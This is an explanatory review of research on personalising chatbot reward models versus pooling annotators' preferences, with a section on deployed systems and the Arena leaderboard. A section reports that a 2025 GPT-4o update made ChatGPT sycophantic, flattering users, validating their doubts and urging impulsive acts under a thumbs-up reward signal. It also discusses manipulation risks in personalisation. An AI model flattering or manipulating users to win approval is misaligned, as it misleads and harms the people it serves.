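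Sun and colleagues conclude that adapting to unseen people from binary choices is fundamentally impossible in context, but their proof covers only a transformer with one layer of simplified attention. The limit comes from that model's simple arithmetic, not from a lack of information in the choices. Chidambaram and colleagues proved that enough varied comparisons reveal a person's weights, and Barreto and colleagues estimate those weights from such choices with logistic regression.

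The proposed remedy is to record how long each choice took. In a standard psychological model, a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold for one option, so stronger preferences produce quicker decisions. Under that model, the score gap equals the average choice divided by twice the average response time. Using this ratio turns the curve back into a straight line, which the simple model can handle.

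Without response times, GPT-2's accuracy was 92.5% for simulated people like those in training and 69.4% for simulated people with different tastes. With response times, it was 90.5% and 87.5%. The researchers also used data from 42 real people choosing between pairs of foods. With 16 examples from an unfamiliar group, adding response times raised accuracy from 63.1% to 70.5%.

The food result is encouraging, but the time an annotator takes to compare two chatbot responses also depends on how long the responses are and how fast the annotator reads. Kaufmann and colleagues found no benefit from response times in MultiPref, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that response times may be hard to collect reliably.

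### Representing a split without knowing who is who

These personal methods require data on which labels came from the same person. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) does not. It trains a set of weighted reward models to be "pairwise calibrated", meaning that for every pair of responses, the total weight of the models that score one response higher matches the share of people who prefer it. In the earlier A, B, C example, two models can match all three votes exactly, which no single set of scores can do. One ranks the responses A, B, C and has a weight of 0.6, and the other ranks them B, C, A and has a weight of 0.4.

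The models needn't correspond to real groups. Suppose people split evenly over whether the carpet answer should be short, and also over whether a reply to a grieving user should mention faith. If one model scores short answers and mentions of faith higher, and another scores long answers and secular replies higher, the pair matches both splits. So would a pair in which one model scores short answers and secular replies higher and the other scores long answers and mentions of faith higher. Halpern and colleagues accept that the labels can't determine which pair reflects the real groups, and aim only to find a set of models that matches the labels.

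A fairly small set of reward models can approximate the share of people who prefer A. If a developer could copy the preferences of k people drawn at random, the mean squared error in that share would be at most 1/(4k). With 25 people, that is at most 0.01, or a typical error of no more than ten percentage points. But the researchers prove that no efficient algorithm can find a perfectly matching set in general, even for one prompt with known vote shares, unless the computer science conjecture P ≠ NP is false. In practice, they add reward models one at a time, training each to reduce the remaining error.

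A small set could still include a model with extreme views. Halpern and colleagues prove that a developer can remove outliers without losing much calibration, but the guarantee is loose. They call a model an outlier if it disagrees with people several times as often as the best possible model does. If the best possible model disagrees 27% of the time, a threshold of four times that rate would exceed 100%, so no model could count as an outlier.

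The trained sets had lower calibration error than the best possible single ranking. This is a weak comparison because a single ranking implies that either everyone or no one prefers A, while an ordinary reward model can predict a share in between, such as 73%. The more useful gain is that each model in the set represents a consistent point of view, so the developer can train a policy for each one. The chatbot could then show several responses, let users pick a policy, or choose one at random with probability proportional to its weight.

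### How much difference the researchers put in

*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) measured how much its simulated users varied. A language model, gpt-6-luna, played students with written profiles and compared answers from six styles of tutor. Differences between profiles accounted for 28% of the variation in the scores with one set of eight hand-written profiles. That share rose to 50% when a different set of eight judged the same questions and answers, so the increase came from how the profiles were written, not from any change in real students.

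The measured benefit of personalising depends on those descriptions. Puech and colleagues scored each method on a scale where 0 is the result of showing two random styles and 100 is the result of always showing the student's two best. For the second set of profiles, showing everyone the same pair of styles, chosen on earlier students, scored 5, while showing each student their best fixed pair, chosen with hindsight, scored 76. For 350 students assembled from a list of traits, where profiles accounted for 30% of the variation, the same two methods scored 17 and 66. The researchers' own method, which learns from earlier students and adapts to each new one, scored 48 for the second set of profiles and 44 for the 350 students.

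Two of the researchers also judged 204 of the comparisons, guessing what each described student would prefer. They agreed with each other 69.6% of the time and with gpt-6-luna 73–74% of the time. This suggests that the language model can predict preferences from the profiles about as well as a person can, but it doesn't show that any real student resembles a profile. Puech and colleagues present their data as a way to test algorithms rather than as evidence of what students want.

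Experimenters also assume how simulated annotators differ, and the assumption often suits the method being tested. Barreto and colleagues' annotators chose by a weighted sum of features, without error, and their method fits a weighted sum. Chakraborty and colleagues built two groups and set their algorithm to find two. Real annotators may choose inconsistently, have no view, or vary along a continuum, so a method that recovers constructed groups perfectly could find little in their labels. The experiments still show that pooled models fail when opposed groups are large enough, and that the labels then contain enough information to do better than a pooled model.

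The older results come from models that developers have long since replaced, including GPT-2, Tulu2-7B and the 2-billion-parameter Gemma. Wang, Gui and colleagues returned to the sentiment-and-brevity task with LLaMA 3.2-3B, and to a three-objective assistant task with Qwen 2.5-7B. They report balanced results at least comparable to MaxMin-RLHF's, with less computation. The failure of pooled models probably doesn't depend on the model's age, because it follows from contradictory labels. Puech and colleagues also saw a version of it with a 2026 model simulating the students. Comparisons with prompted chatbots are more likely to be out of date. Barreto and colleagues found that, given ten examples, their method predicted the preferences of two of three simulated users better than Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o did, and roughly tied on the third. Newer language models may be better at inferring a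 person's tastes from ten examples.

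## Tests on real people's labels: whether modelling individuals predicts them better

Researchers can test whether real annotators differ enough to matter by fitting a model to some of each person's choices and checking whether it predicts the rest better than a single model fitted to everyone's choices.

### Splitting a person's weights in two

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) adapts an idea from recommendation systems. Film ratings can be arranged in a table with a row for each viewer and a column for each film, which is mostly empty because nobody has seen most films. If every row is a blend of a few common patterns of taste, a few ratings from each person are enough to estimate the rest. A chatbot can write far too many responses for each to have its own column, so LoRe trains a network that gives any response several scores, one for each pattern. A user's reward is a weighted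 average of those scores, and the weights can't be negative. Apart from that limit, the structure is the same as the reward features of Barreto and colleagues, and it adapts to new users in the same way.

A single set of weights mixes what someone shares with everyone else and what is particular to her. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, separate the two:

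w_u = w̄ + δ_u

Here w̄ is the same for everyone and δ_u is user u's difference from it. The method learns both together with the scores, and penalises large values of either so that it doesn't just memorise the training labels. Weights can be negative, so one user can dislike what another likes.

Suppose the network gives each response two scores. On the carpet question, response A beats B by 2 on one score and loses by 1 on the other. With shared weights of 0.5 and 0, the weighted gap is 1, and the model predicts that a typical person picks A 73% of the time. If Ben's personal part adds 0 and 2 to those weights, his gap is 1 − 2 = −1, and the model predicts that he picks A 27% of the time. Setting everyone's personal part to zero makes the model an ordinary pooled one, and the change in held-out accuracy shows how much the personal part contributed.

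### No gain from the personal part

The main test used 200 English-language annotators from Community Alignment, the dataset from five countries. Each had at least 50 usable comparisons, and the median annotator had 225. An existing 8-billion-parameter reward model, kept frozen, turned each response into a list of 4,096 numbers, and the method learned its scores from those lists.

The frozen model's own score predicted 64.0% of held-out choices, and Reward Basis Decomposition added 3.0 percentage points. Removing the personal part lowered accuracy by 0.07 points, less than the 0.19-point spread between runs, so the improvement came from the shared part, which adjusts the model to this population rather than to each person.

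Eldagla and colleagues then fitted the shared part on 140 of the annotators and treated the other 60 as new users, learning only a personal part for each of them:

| Comparisons from each new user | Frozen model | Shared part only | Shared and personal parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63.8% | 66.6% | 65.4% |
| 10 | 63.8% | 66.6% | 65.5% |
| 25 | 63.8% | 66.6% | 66.3% |
| 50 | 63.8% | 66.6% | 66.1% |

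Personalising the model never improved its predictions. With five comparisons, it made them 1.2 points worse, although results varied by about as much between runs. The drop was probably due to the personal part of the model fitting noise.

The researchers also measured how much better a direction learned from a user's own labels predicts her choices than one learned from another user's labels. For 60 simulated users with assigned tastes, the user's own direction was 40 points more accurate. On Community Alignment and PRISM, the difference was about zero.

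One result strongly supports pooling. When the researchers split 941 Community Alignment annotators into two halves, the shared direction from one half predicted 67.0% of the other half's choices, and the other half's own direction predicted 67.2%. But it matters which annotators and prompts the pooled labels come from. A shared direction learned from PRISM predicted only 59.8% of choices in Community Alignment, fewer than the frozen model predicted without adjustment.

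### A bug behind earlier results

These findings conflict with the LoRe paper, which reported better predictions for both familiar and new users. Eldagla and colleagues could not reproduce its accuracies and traced the difference to the code that prepared the data. The code stored each chosen response as plain text but each rejected response as a list, so the rejected ones reached the model with stray brackets and quotation marks, which it could use to tell them from the chosen ones.

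With the bug, held-out accuracy was about 98%, which is implausible for real preferences because people often contradict themselves when asked the same question twice. When Eldagla and colleagues formatted both responses the same way, accuracy fell to about 59%, no better than the frozen model's. They attribute the inflated figures to this bug, citing private correspondence with LoRe's authors.

On the corrected Community Alignment data, LoRe scored 3.2 points below the frozen model. It predicted 99.5% of its training comparisons but only 61% of new ones, so it had largely memorised the labels. With a single score instead of several, it could memorise less and nearly matched the frozen model. Its poor result therefore reflects weak safeguards against overfitting more than any flaw in personal weights. The null result for individuals is based on Reward Basis Decomposition, which had such safeguards.

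### Why the personal part might not help

The penalty on large personal parts could have hidden real differences between people, but removing it didn't change the result.

People may have given too few labels for personalising to help. This is a reasonable worry about PRISM, which has roughly a tenth as many comparisons per person as Community Alignment. It is a weaker worry about Community Alignment, where personalising didn't help even the 141 annotators with at least 200 comparisons, or the 37 with at least 250.

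In a broader test, *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 15 algorithms for predicting individuals' ratings on 46 datasets of texts rated for qualities such as politeness or hatefulness. The algorithms were not significantly better at predicting people who had given more labels. However, the study is correlational, and people who label a lot may differ from others in ways that make them harder to predict. Rating a sentence for politeness is also a different task from choosing between two chatbot responses.

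Noisy labels would make the shortage worse. If the average person picks the warmer of two responses half the time and Ann picks it 55% of the time, she would have to judge nearly 400 such pairs before her preference clearly stood out from chance. Most annotators in Community Alignment made fewer comparisons than that in total, and many of their pairs probably didn't differ in warmth.

Noise also limits how well any model can do. In the test that repeated questions after three days, people seemed to give their usual answer about 80% of the time. If that figure applied here, a perfect model would predict 80% of choices, compared with 67% for the shared model. Some of that 13-point gap could come from personal taste, but it could also come from preferences that everyone shares and the frozen model doesn't represent.

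The method also assumes that a person's taste is a single direction in the space defined by the frozen model's 4,096 numbers. That model learned from pooled preferences, so it may have discarded features on which people disagree. A single direction also might not capture a taste that depends on the situation, such as wanting detail about medicine and brevity about cooking.

Eldagla and colleagues planted differences between users in PRISM to check that the method could find them in realistic data. They divided the users into two groups with opposite preferences along one direction and altered the numbers for each pair of responses to match. With 15 comparisons per user, held-out accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, while a single direction for everyone reached only 57%. This is good evidence against large, sharply opposed camps in the real labels, at least along directions that the frozen model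 represents.

It is much weaker evidence against subtler differences, as the researchers acknowledge. The smallest signal they planted was half as large as the typical difference between two responses. If that difference were spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, its size along any one direction would typically be 1/64 of the total, so the planted signal would be about 32 times as strong as an ordinary feature. Having only two groups also made the task easier, because the method could learn each taste from many users. In the artificial dataset, where everyone's taste was different, the method matched only about half of the users to their own planted direction, even though those users never made mistakes.

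Perhaps individual differences are small. In Community Alignment, word count alone predicted 50.8% of held-out choices, which is close to chance. Either most people didn't care about length, or those who preferred longer answers cancelled out those who preferred shorter ones. If they cancelled out, the personal part should have helped, provided the frozen model represents length, which it very likely does. This fits the suspicion that many splits that researchers attribute to verbosity don't come from a firm preference for long or short answers.

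The average could still hide gains for a few unusual people. If ten of the 200 annotators gained five points each and the rest gained nothing, overall accuracy would rise by a quarter of a point, too little to notice. Weak differences between annotators, combined with noisy labels, seem the most likely explanation, but the frozen model's limits are a serious alternative.

### Learning from a person's own examples

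Giving a language model someone's past choices doesn't require assuming that her taste is a single direction. For *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) had 32 professional annotators judge pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. For each task, 21 of them made 100 judgements each, choosing A, B or neutral. The researchers showed a language model up to eight of an annotator's judgements and had it predict others by the same annotator. As a control, they also had it predict them from a different annotator's examples.

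| Examples shown | Harmlessness, own examples | Harmlessness, another person's | Helpfulness, own examples | Helpfulness, another person's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.3% | 44.5% | 49.6% | 45.6% |
| 2 | 47.1% | 44.7% | 51.6% | 47.3% |
| 4 | 49.6% | 45.4% | 52.2% | 47.4% |
| 8 | 50.1% | 46.0% | 52.5% | 48.3% |

The model predicted a person's choices about four points better from her own examples than from another person's, and the overall advantage was statistically significant on both tasks. On harmlessness, the advantage grew from zero as the model saw more examples, as expected if it was learning about the person. On helpfulness, the advantage was already four points with one example and barely changed with more. Part of that early advantage may be due to two helpfulness annotators who hardly ever chose neutral, because the researchers didn't let the model predict neutral for them.

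The gain is real but modest, and on average the predictions were not significantly better than always guessing each annotator's most common label. Neutral answers may also explain some of the difference from Eldagla's result. Among the ten annotators who did both tasks, those who often chose neutral on one also tended to do so on the other (a correlation of 0.73). People differ consistently in how readily they call a tie, but this isn't a preference for some kinds of response over others, and a dataset of forced choices wouldn't record it.

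He and colleagues also compared these predictions with a consensus baseline, the majority label among the three people who judged each pair. The majority label matched individuals' labels 80% of the time on harmlessness and 77% on helpfulness, far more often than the language model did. But the majority includes the vote of the person being predicted, so even three people choosing at random among three labels would match their own majority, when there was one, 71% of the time. The baseline therefore shows very little about how well a group's opinion predicts the labels of someone outside it.

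The researchers put more weight on cases where an annotator disagreed with that majority. By definition, the majority label is wrong in all of these cases. The model predicted the annotator's exact label in 37% of them on harmlessness and 36% on helpfulness, only slightly above the 33% expected from random guessing.

Asking annotators for their reasons helped more. They watched a replay of their own work and explained each judgement aloud. Adding these explanations to the examples raised average accuracy from 48.9% to 50.5% on harmlessness and from 50.1% to 53.7% on helpfulness. However, an explanation took about five minutes, while a judgement took less than one.

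Annotators who often disagreed with the others were harder to predict on both tasks, and Lowmanstone and colleagues found the same pattern across their 46 datasets. Personal models therefore tend to be least accurate for the people who could benefit most from them. Some of these people may have unusual tastes that the models fail to learn, and others may label inconsistently.

### Pairs built to differ in personal fit

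The two answers in most preference pairs differ in general quality as well as in how well they suit a particular user. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate personal fit in *Personalized RewardBench*. They took 2,830 questions, each from a different user, with a list of points that the user wanted covered. For each question, Gemini-3-Flash, a Google language model, wrote one answer meant to cover those points and one meant to avoid them. A reward model is right if it gives the first answer the higher score.

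Gemini-3-Flash itself had the best result, 75.94%, on questions about lifestyle and personal development. Ma and colleagues conclude that current reward models struggle with personalisation. But the models in this test were given only the question and the answers, with no information about the user, so they could not personalise. If the answers differed only in personal fit, these models should have scored about 50%.

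The score of 76% suggests that the preferred answers were better for most people. Human raters gave them between 4.89 and 4.97 out of 5 for general helpfulness, compared with 4.30 to 4.55 for the rejected ones. The researchers attribute the above-chance scores to an overlap between what individual users want and what people want in general. The users did not choose between the two answers, so the benchmark tests whether a model can recognise a user's listed wishes rather than predict a real choice.

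Giving the reward models users' past questions made the models less accurate. When a separate model first turned that history into a list of what the user probably wanted, accuracy recovered and often passed its original level. A person's history can therefore contain useful information that an ordinary reward model fails to use.

### Training on different groups' labels

Developers could also personalise by group, which would give them far more labels to learn from. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses to prompts about gender. They estimated that men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did, and that Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did.

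The researchers then trained separate language models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. The model trained on liberal participants' ratings scored 5.0 percentage points better on emotional awareness than the one trained on conservative participants' ratings, and the model trained on white participants' ratings scored 4.7 points better than the one trained on Black participants' ratings. On toxicity, the model trained on women's ratings did 3.4 points better than the one trained on men's. So the choice of annotators can change how a chatbot behaves. But calling one model better assumes a single standard for toxicity or emotional awareness, and these groups disagree about that standard. A more direct test would be to ask members of each group whether they prefer the model trained on their own group's ratings.

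Group membership also predicts an individual's judgments poorly. Agreement on toxicity within each group (Krippendorff's α) was only 0.33 to 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement. A chatbot that used the "female" model for every woman would be wrong for many of them.

Ali and colleagues also report that training on every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on the majority's rating for each response. This result gives some support for keeping disagreement in the data, but majority voting also leaves fewer training examples, which could explain part of the difference.

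### The argument over whether to personalise

Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that pooling serves an average user who may not exist. Someone in the minority on tone, detail and formality gets a chatbot that is wrong for her on all three. Gârbacea says personalising would help such people without making anyone else worse off.

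The tests on Community Alignment suggest that this promise is overstated. Personalising didn't improve predictions for the 60 new users, and may have made them slightly worse when only a few comparisons were available. Gârbacea cites improvements of 15–30% on LaMP, a benchmark of personalised language tasks, but those results don't show that a model can predict which of two chatbot responses someone will prefer.

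One objection to personalising is that chatbots trained on pooled preferences already satisfy hundreds of millions of people. Gârbacea answers that satisfied users have never tried a personalised chatbot, and that high average satisfaction can hide a badly served minority. Both points are fair, but they only show that satisfaction figures can't settle whether personalising is better.

Critics also worry about the resources needed to maintain a model for every user. Gârbacea points out that a developer can store a small set of adjustments for each person instead of a whole model, and that one graphics processor can serve thousands of these. A developer can also put a user's preferences in the prompt, which requires no retraining. These methods avoid most of the extra computing. Her expectation that a few examples per user will be enough data is less convincing. She also answers the objection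 that preferences are too unstable to learn from, replying that some are stable, such as a preferred style. She says the rest call for more sophisticated models, but those would have more to learn from the same noisy labels.

Another concern is that regulators and researchers can't easily audit chatbots that behave differently for each user, or hold their developers to a common standard. Gârbacea proposes "bounded personalization", which would let style, length, format and level of expertise vary freely. Personalization would need safeguards on value-laden subjects and for vulnerable users. Accuracy, safety information and protection of other people would be the same for everyone.

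It is hard to separate what each user should control from what should be universal. Suppose a user who always picks short, plain answers asks how to get wine out of a carpet. She can choose the length, but a warning about bleach is safety information, and a chatbot that has learned to be brief might leave it out. Someone also has to decide what belongs in the universal part. Gârbacea suggests public deliberation and a way to contest the rules, which again means combining many people's judgements. Personalising reduces the number of questions that need a collective answer, but some will always remain.

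Personalised chatbots could also create filter bubbles by telling people what they already believe. Gârbacea acknowledges this risk and would require chatbots to present a range of views, noting that many people don't want to be trapped in a bubble. She adds that chatbots trained on pooled preferences also narrow opinion, citing a study in which heavy use of language models led to a nearly 70% increase in essays that stayed neutral on a contested question. Her remedy is sensible, but developers would have to decide how often to override the preferences that users seem to express through their choices.

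Manipulation is the hardest objection to answer. Gârbacea acknowledges that a system which learns someone's values, biases and emotional weaknesses could use them to persuade that person, or gradually shift their preferences towards whatever is profitable. It could also infer their politics or health from choices that seem harmless. She replies that imposing the majority's preferences on everyone is also a form of manipulation. This only partly answers the objection, because a uniform chatbot can push everyone in the same direction but can't exploit one person's fears. Her practical proposals are stronger. She wants users to be able to see, correct and delete what a system has learned about them, and independent auditors to test the system for abuse.

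A user can also tell the chatbot that she wants short answers. The developer then doesn't have to infer her taste from noisy comparisons, and she can see the instruction and change it, so the null results aren't evidence against this kind of personalising. But it works only for preferences that people can put into words. Bose and colleagues wanted to learn preferences from choices partly because people often find it difficult to describe them.

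## Observation of deployed systems

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT used at the time, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the chatbot sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the chatbot flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its chatbots with several reward signals, which cover whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe and in line with the company's published rules, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT users, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

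Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 1 point higher than a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering one 1.5 points higher. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, the honest answer is ahead by 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. If each signal has half the weight, the flattering answer is ahead by 0.25. OpenAI has not given the real weights in its accounts of the episode, so this example shows only how such a shift could happen.

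The tests before launch didn't catch the problem. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, and the results of its other offline tests were generally good. It also gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the chatbot's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went with the users' response, which it later called the wrong decision. The user trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and side-by-side preferences, so it was poorly suited to catching a fault in a signal based on those same thumbs ratings.

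In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback. Outsiders mostly agreed, and some went further. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, called it risky to train on thumbs-up data at all. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as the pursuit of human approval, sometimes by exploiting evaluators' quirks instead of giving better answers. These interpretations are reasonable, but they rest on OpenAI's account, not on independent access to its training data.

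The published facts about the flattery can be explained at least as well without pooling as with it. If nearly everyone clicks thumbs-up when a chatbot praises them, a reward model fitted to each user separately would also train the chatbot to flatter them, perhaps more skilfully. The fault would then lie in asking users for a rating too early and giving it too much weight against other qualities. Pooling would be to blame if many users disliked the flattery and a majority outvoted them. OpenAI hasn't reported how ratings differed between users, so outsiders can't tell whether this happened.

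OpenAI said it would start testing for sycophancy before launches and would block a launch over bad behaviour even when user trials looked good. It also promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which resembles collecting ratings after people have acted on an answer. It acknowledged that one default personality could not suit all 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI thereby conceded the critics' point about differences between people, though it didn't say that those differences had caused the April failure.

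### Separating style from substance

Chatbot Arena, the public leaderboard now called Arena, gives outsiders more information. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for one. Arena then uses everyone's votes to fit a single Bradley–Terry score for each model, so each score combines votes from different people on different subjects.

In August 2024, the leaderboard's researchers tried to find out how much of a model's score came from style. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added terms to the formula for an answer's length and its numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. With length alone, the formula becomes

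P(left model wins) = σ(s_left − s_right + γz)

where s is a model's score, z is the difference in length divided by the combined length, and γ measures how much voters favour length. Dividing by the combined length makes 20 extra tokens (words or pieces of words) matter more in a 40-token answer than in a 520-token one.

Suppose one model writes 600 tokens and another writes 200, so the normalized length difference z is 400/800 = 0.5, and the first model wins 60% of the votes. The ordinary score gap is about 0.41. If the length coefficient γ is 1, length contributes 0.5, and the controlled gap is about −0.09. At equal length, the first model's expected share of the votes is only 48%. The fit can estimate γ because the lengths of the two models' answers vary from prompt to prompt.

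Style control changed the ranking noticeably. The small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-3.1-405B rose. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first. Length had by far the largest effect of any style feature.

This is good evidence that a single score can hide a trade-off between aspects, but it is an imperfect measure of substance. Li and colleagues point out that working through a reasoning problem step by step can make an answer both longer and better, so controlling for length removes some of the credit for quality. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and Li, 2025), a later version of the analysis that also controls for emojis and emotional tone, has the same weakness.

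Style control also uses one γ for everybody. It removes the average voter's taste for length, but someone who wants long answers may be better served by the original ranking. The average taste also varies by setting. In Community Alignment, word count alone predicted people's choices barely better than chance. Arena found that style had different effects on its search leaderboard, and in August 2025 it returned to the ordinary formula there while it investigated.

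### Private tests and Llama 4

A public score also gives developers a target. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on about two million votes and 243 models. They found that some companies had privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models. The researchers disclosed that most of them worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard.

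To measure the advantage, they submitted two identical copies of one Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the gap was ordinary statistical noise, and the margins of error support this. Each score's margin was about 21 points, so chance alone would produce a gap at least this large roughly a quarter of the time.

But noise makes picking the best score misleading. With errors of that size, the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 22 points too high. Singh and colleagues also simulated the gain but report it inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 from 20 in another. Arena objected that the size of the simulated gain depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions varied. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking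 towards zero as new votes came in.

Fresh votes correct for luck but don't remove real differences between versions, and Arena argues that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. That argument is fair if the pooled vote measures what people want from a chatbot. But if voters share a weakness for confident or cheerful answers, testing many versions and keeping the winner exploits that weakness, much as training against a reward model does.

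Developers could also train on Arena's data. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training examples from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Gains on other tasks were limited. Arena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a language model as its judge, so the result doesn't show how much human voters would prefer the retrained model.

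Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on the leaderboard in early April 2025. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* reports that users were puzzled because they thought it was worse than some models ranked below it. The version on the leaderboard was different from the one Meta had released. In a statement reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), the leaderboard's organisers said Meta should have made clear that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference". They published more than 2,000 of the customised model's contests and added the public version to the leaderboard.

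This shows that a developer can tune a model to do very well in pooled votes. The voters may still have been right about the answers they saw, because the disappointed users were using a different model.

### How Arena ranks models in 2026

Arena still uses the Bradley–Terry formula but has changed much of the method around it. Since July 2025, it has given less weight to comparisons that appear more often, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. The weighting matters because Borda-style rankings depend on which alternatives people see. Reweighting corrects for how often models are compared, but the choice of models to include can still affect the order.

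Since September 2025, Arena has also removed votes from people with "statistically anomalous voting patterns". This should exclude people who click at random, but it might also exclude people with unusual tastes. The changelog entry doesn't define "anomalous".

In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into side-by-side comparisons partway through. It found that these voters favoured the answer on the left, and that a model had an advantage if it came from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies. Arena added a term for each bias, as it had for style. The same approach could work for any hidden context that someone records, but the published method has no term for the voter's own tastes.

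Arena still lets companies test several private versions of a model. Its policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, labels the score of a model that was tested anonymously and then released "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive, which deals with scores that were high by luck. But Arena gives the results of private tests only to the developer, so the public doesn't see how many rejected versions scored worse. Singh and colleagues had asked it to publish every result and suggested a limit of three versions at a time.

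Arena has also launched a leaderboard for AI agents, in June 2026, that goes beyond votes by using user behaviour such as downloading a file, retrying a request or expressing disapproval. A pleasant style may affect these signals less than it affects votes, although a download doesn't prove that the file was any good.

### Whether users would rank the models differently

In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) used Arena's votes to rank 20 older models separately for each of 115 people who had voted at least 25 times. They compared each person's ranking with the pooled one, using a correlation that is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The average was 0.43 with Elo ratings and only 0.04 with Bradley–Terry scores. They conclude that the pooled ranking is actively misleading for most users.

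Noise could explain much of this. The average user asked 59 questions. If each question led to one vote, each model appeared about six times, and a win rate based on six contests has a typical error of about 20 percentage points. If the models' true win rates had a standard deviation of 15 points, the expected correlation would be only about 0.6 for someone with 59 votes and 0.43 for someone with 25, even if everyone had identical tastes.

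The gap between the two methods is another warning, since both used the same votes. It is more likely to arise because Bradley–Terry scores are unstable with so few votes than because they capture individual preferences better, as Gârbacea and colleagues suggest. For example, a model that wins all three of its contests has no finite best-fitting score unless the method limits extreme scores. Splitting each person's votes in half would show whether the two halves produce rankings that agree.

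They also predicted users' ratings of the models from the subjects and style of their questions. This reduced the average error for Elo ratings by 35% compared with predicting the same average ratings for everyone. But they tested this on only 18 people and used the same 18 to choose the design of their networks, so the result looks better than it would for new users. Even a real improvement might reflect what people ask about rather than their taste in answers. A programmer and a historian with the same taste could need different models because one model is better at code and the other at history.

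### Chatbots' opinions and the public's

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) studied deployed models by giving them questions from Pew Research Center polls. OpenAI models trained with human feedback leaned further towards the views of liberal, well-educated and wealthier Americans than earlier models did. One of the feedback-trained models put more than 99% of its probability on approving of President Biden, although the public was divided.

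The second finding resembles the carpet example, where a weak drift penalty turned a 73% preference into near certainty. The political lean has other possible explanations, including which contractors OpenAI hired and what instructions they received.

The five-country survey by Zhang, Milli and colleagues makes pooling seem even less likely to be the main cause of such a lean. Nearly all the newer models they tested were secular and self-expressive, while people's own choices clustered around the middle of both scales. Pooling the choices of a representative sample would probably have pulled the models towards the middle. The models' lean more likely comes from their training text, unrepresentative annotators, company rules or a narrow range of responses for annotators to choose from. A survey of finished models can't show how much each contributed.

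### What developers disclose

In its accounts of the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it uses several reward signals with different weights rather than one overall preference score. It didn't disclose the weights, how many reward models it uses, who labelled the data behind the primary signal, or whether it records which labels came from the same person. It also didn't say whether the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal accounted for who was clicking.

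In April 2025, users could already write custom instructions for ChatGPT, and OpenAI said it was working on letting them choose from several default personalities. We can't tell from these settings how the company trained the default personality, which still matters to anyone who never changes it.

Arena is more open about its rankings. It publishes its code and some of its data, and it says in its 2026 policy that it shares conversations with developers when it tests their unreleased models. Outsiders still can't tell from this whether a particular company used those conversations to train a reward model.

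None of these cases shows the effect of pooling alone, because too many other things also changed or differed between the models. OpenAI could have learned more about its April failure by retraining the same model without the thumbs signal and changing nothing else, but it reported no such comparison. Even that would have tested only the effect of adding the signal, so testing pooling would take another version, trained on the same clicks, with a reward that depended on which user made them.
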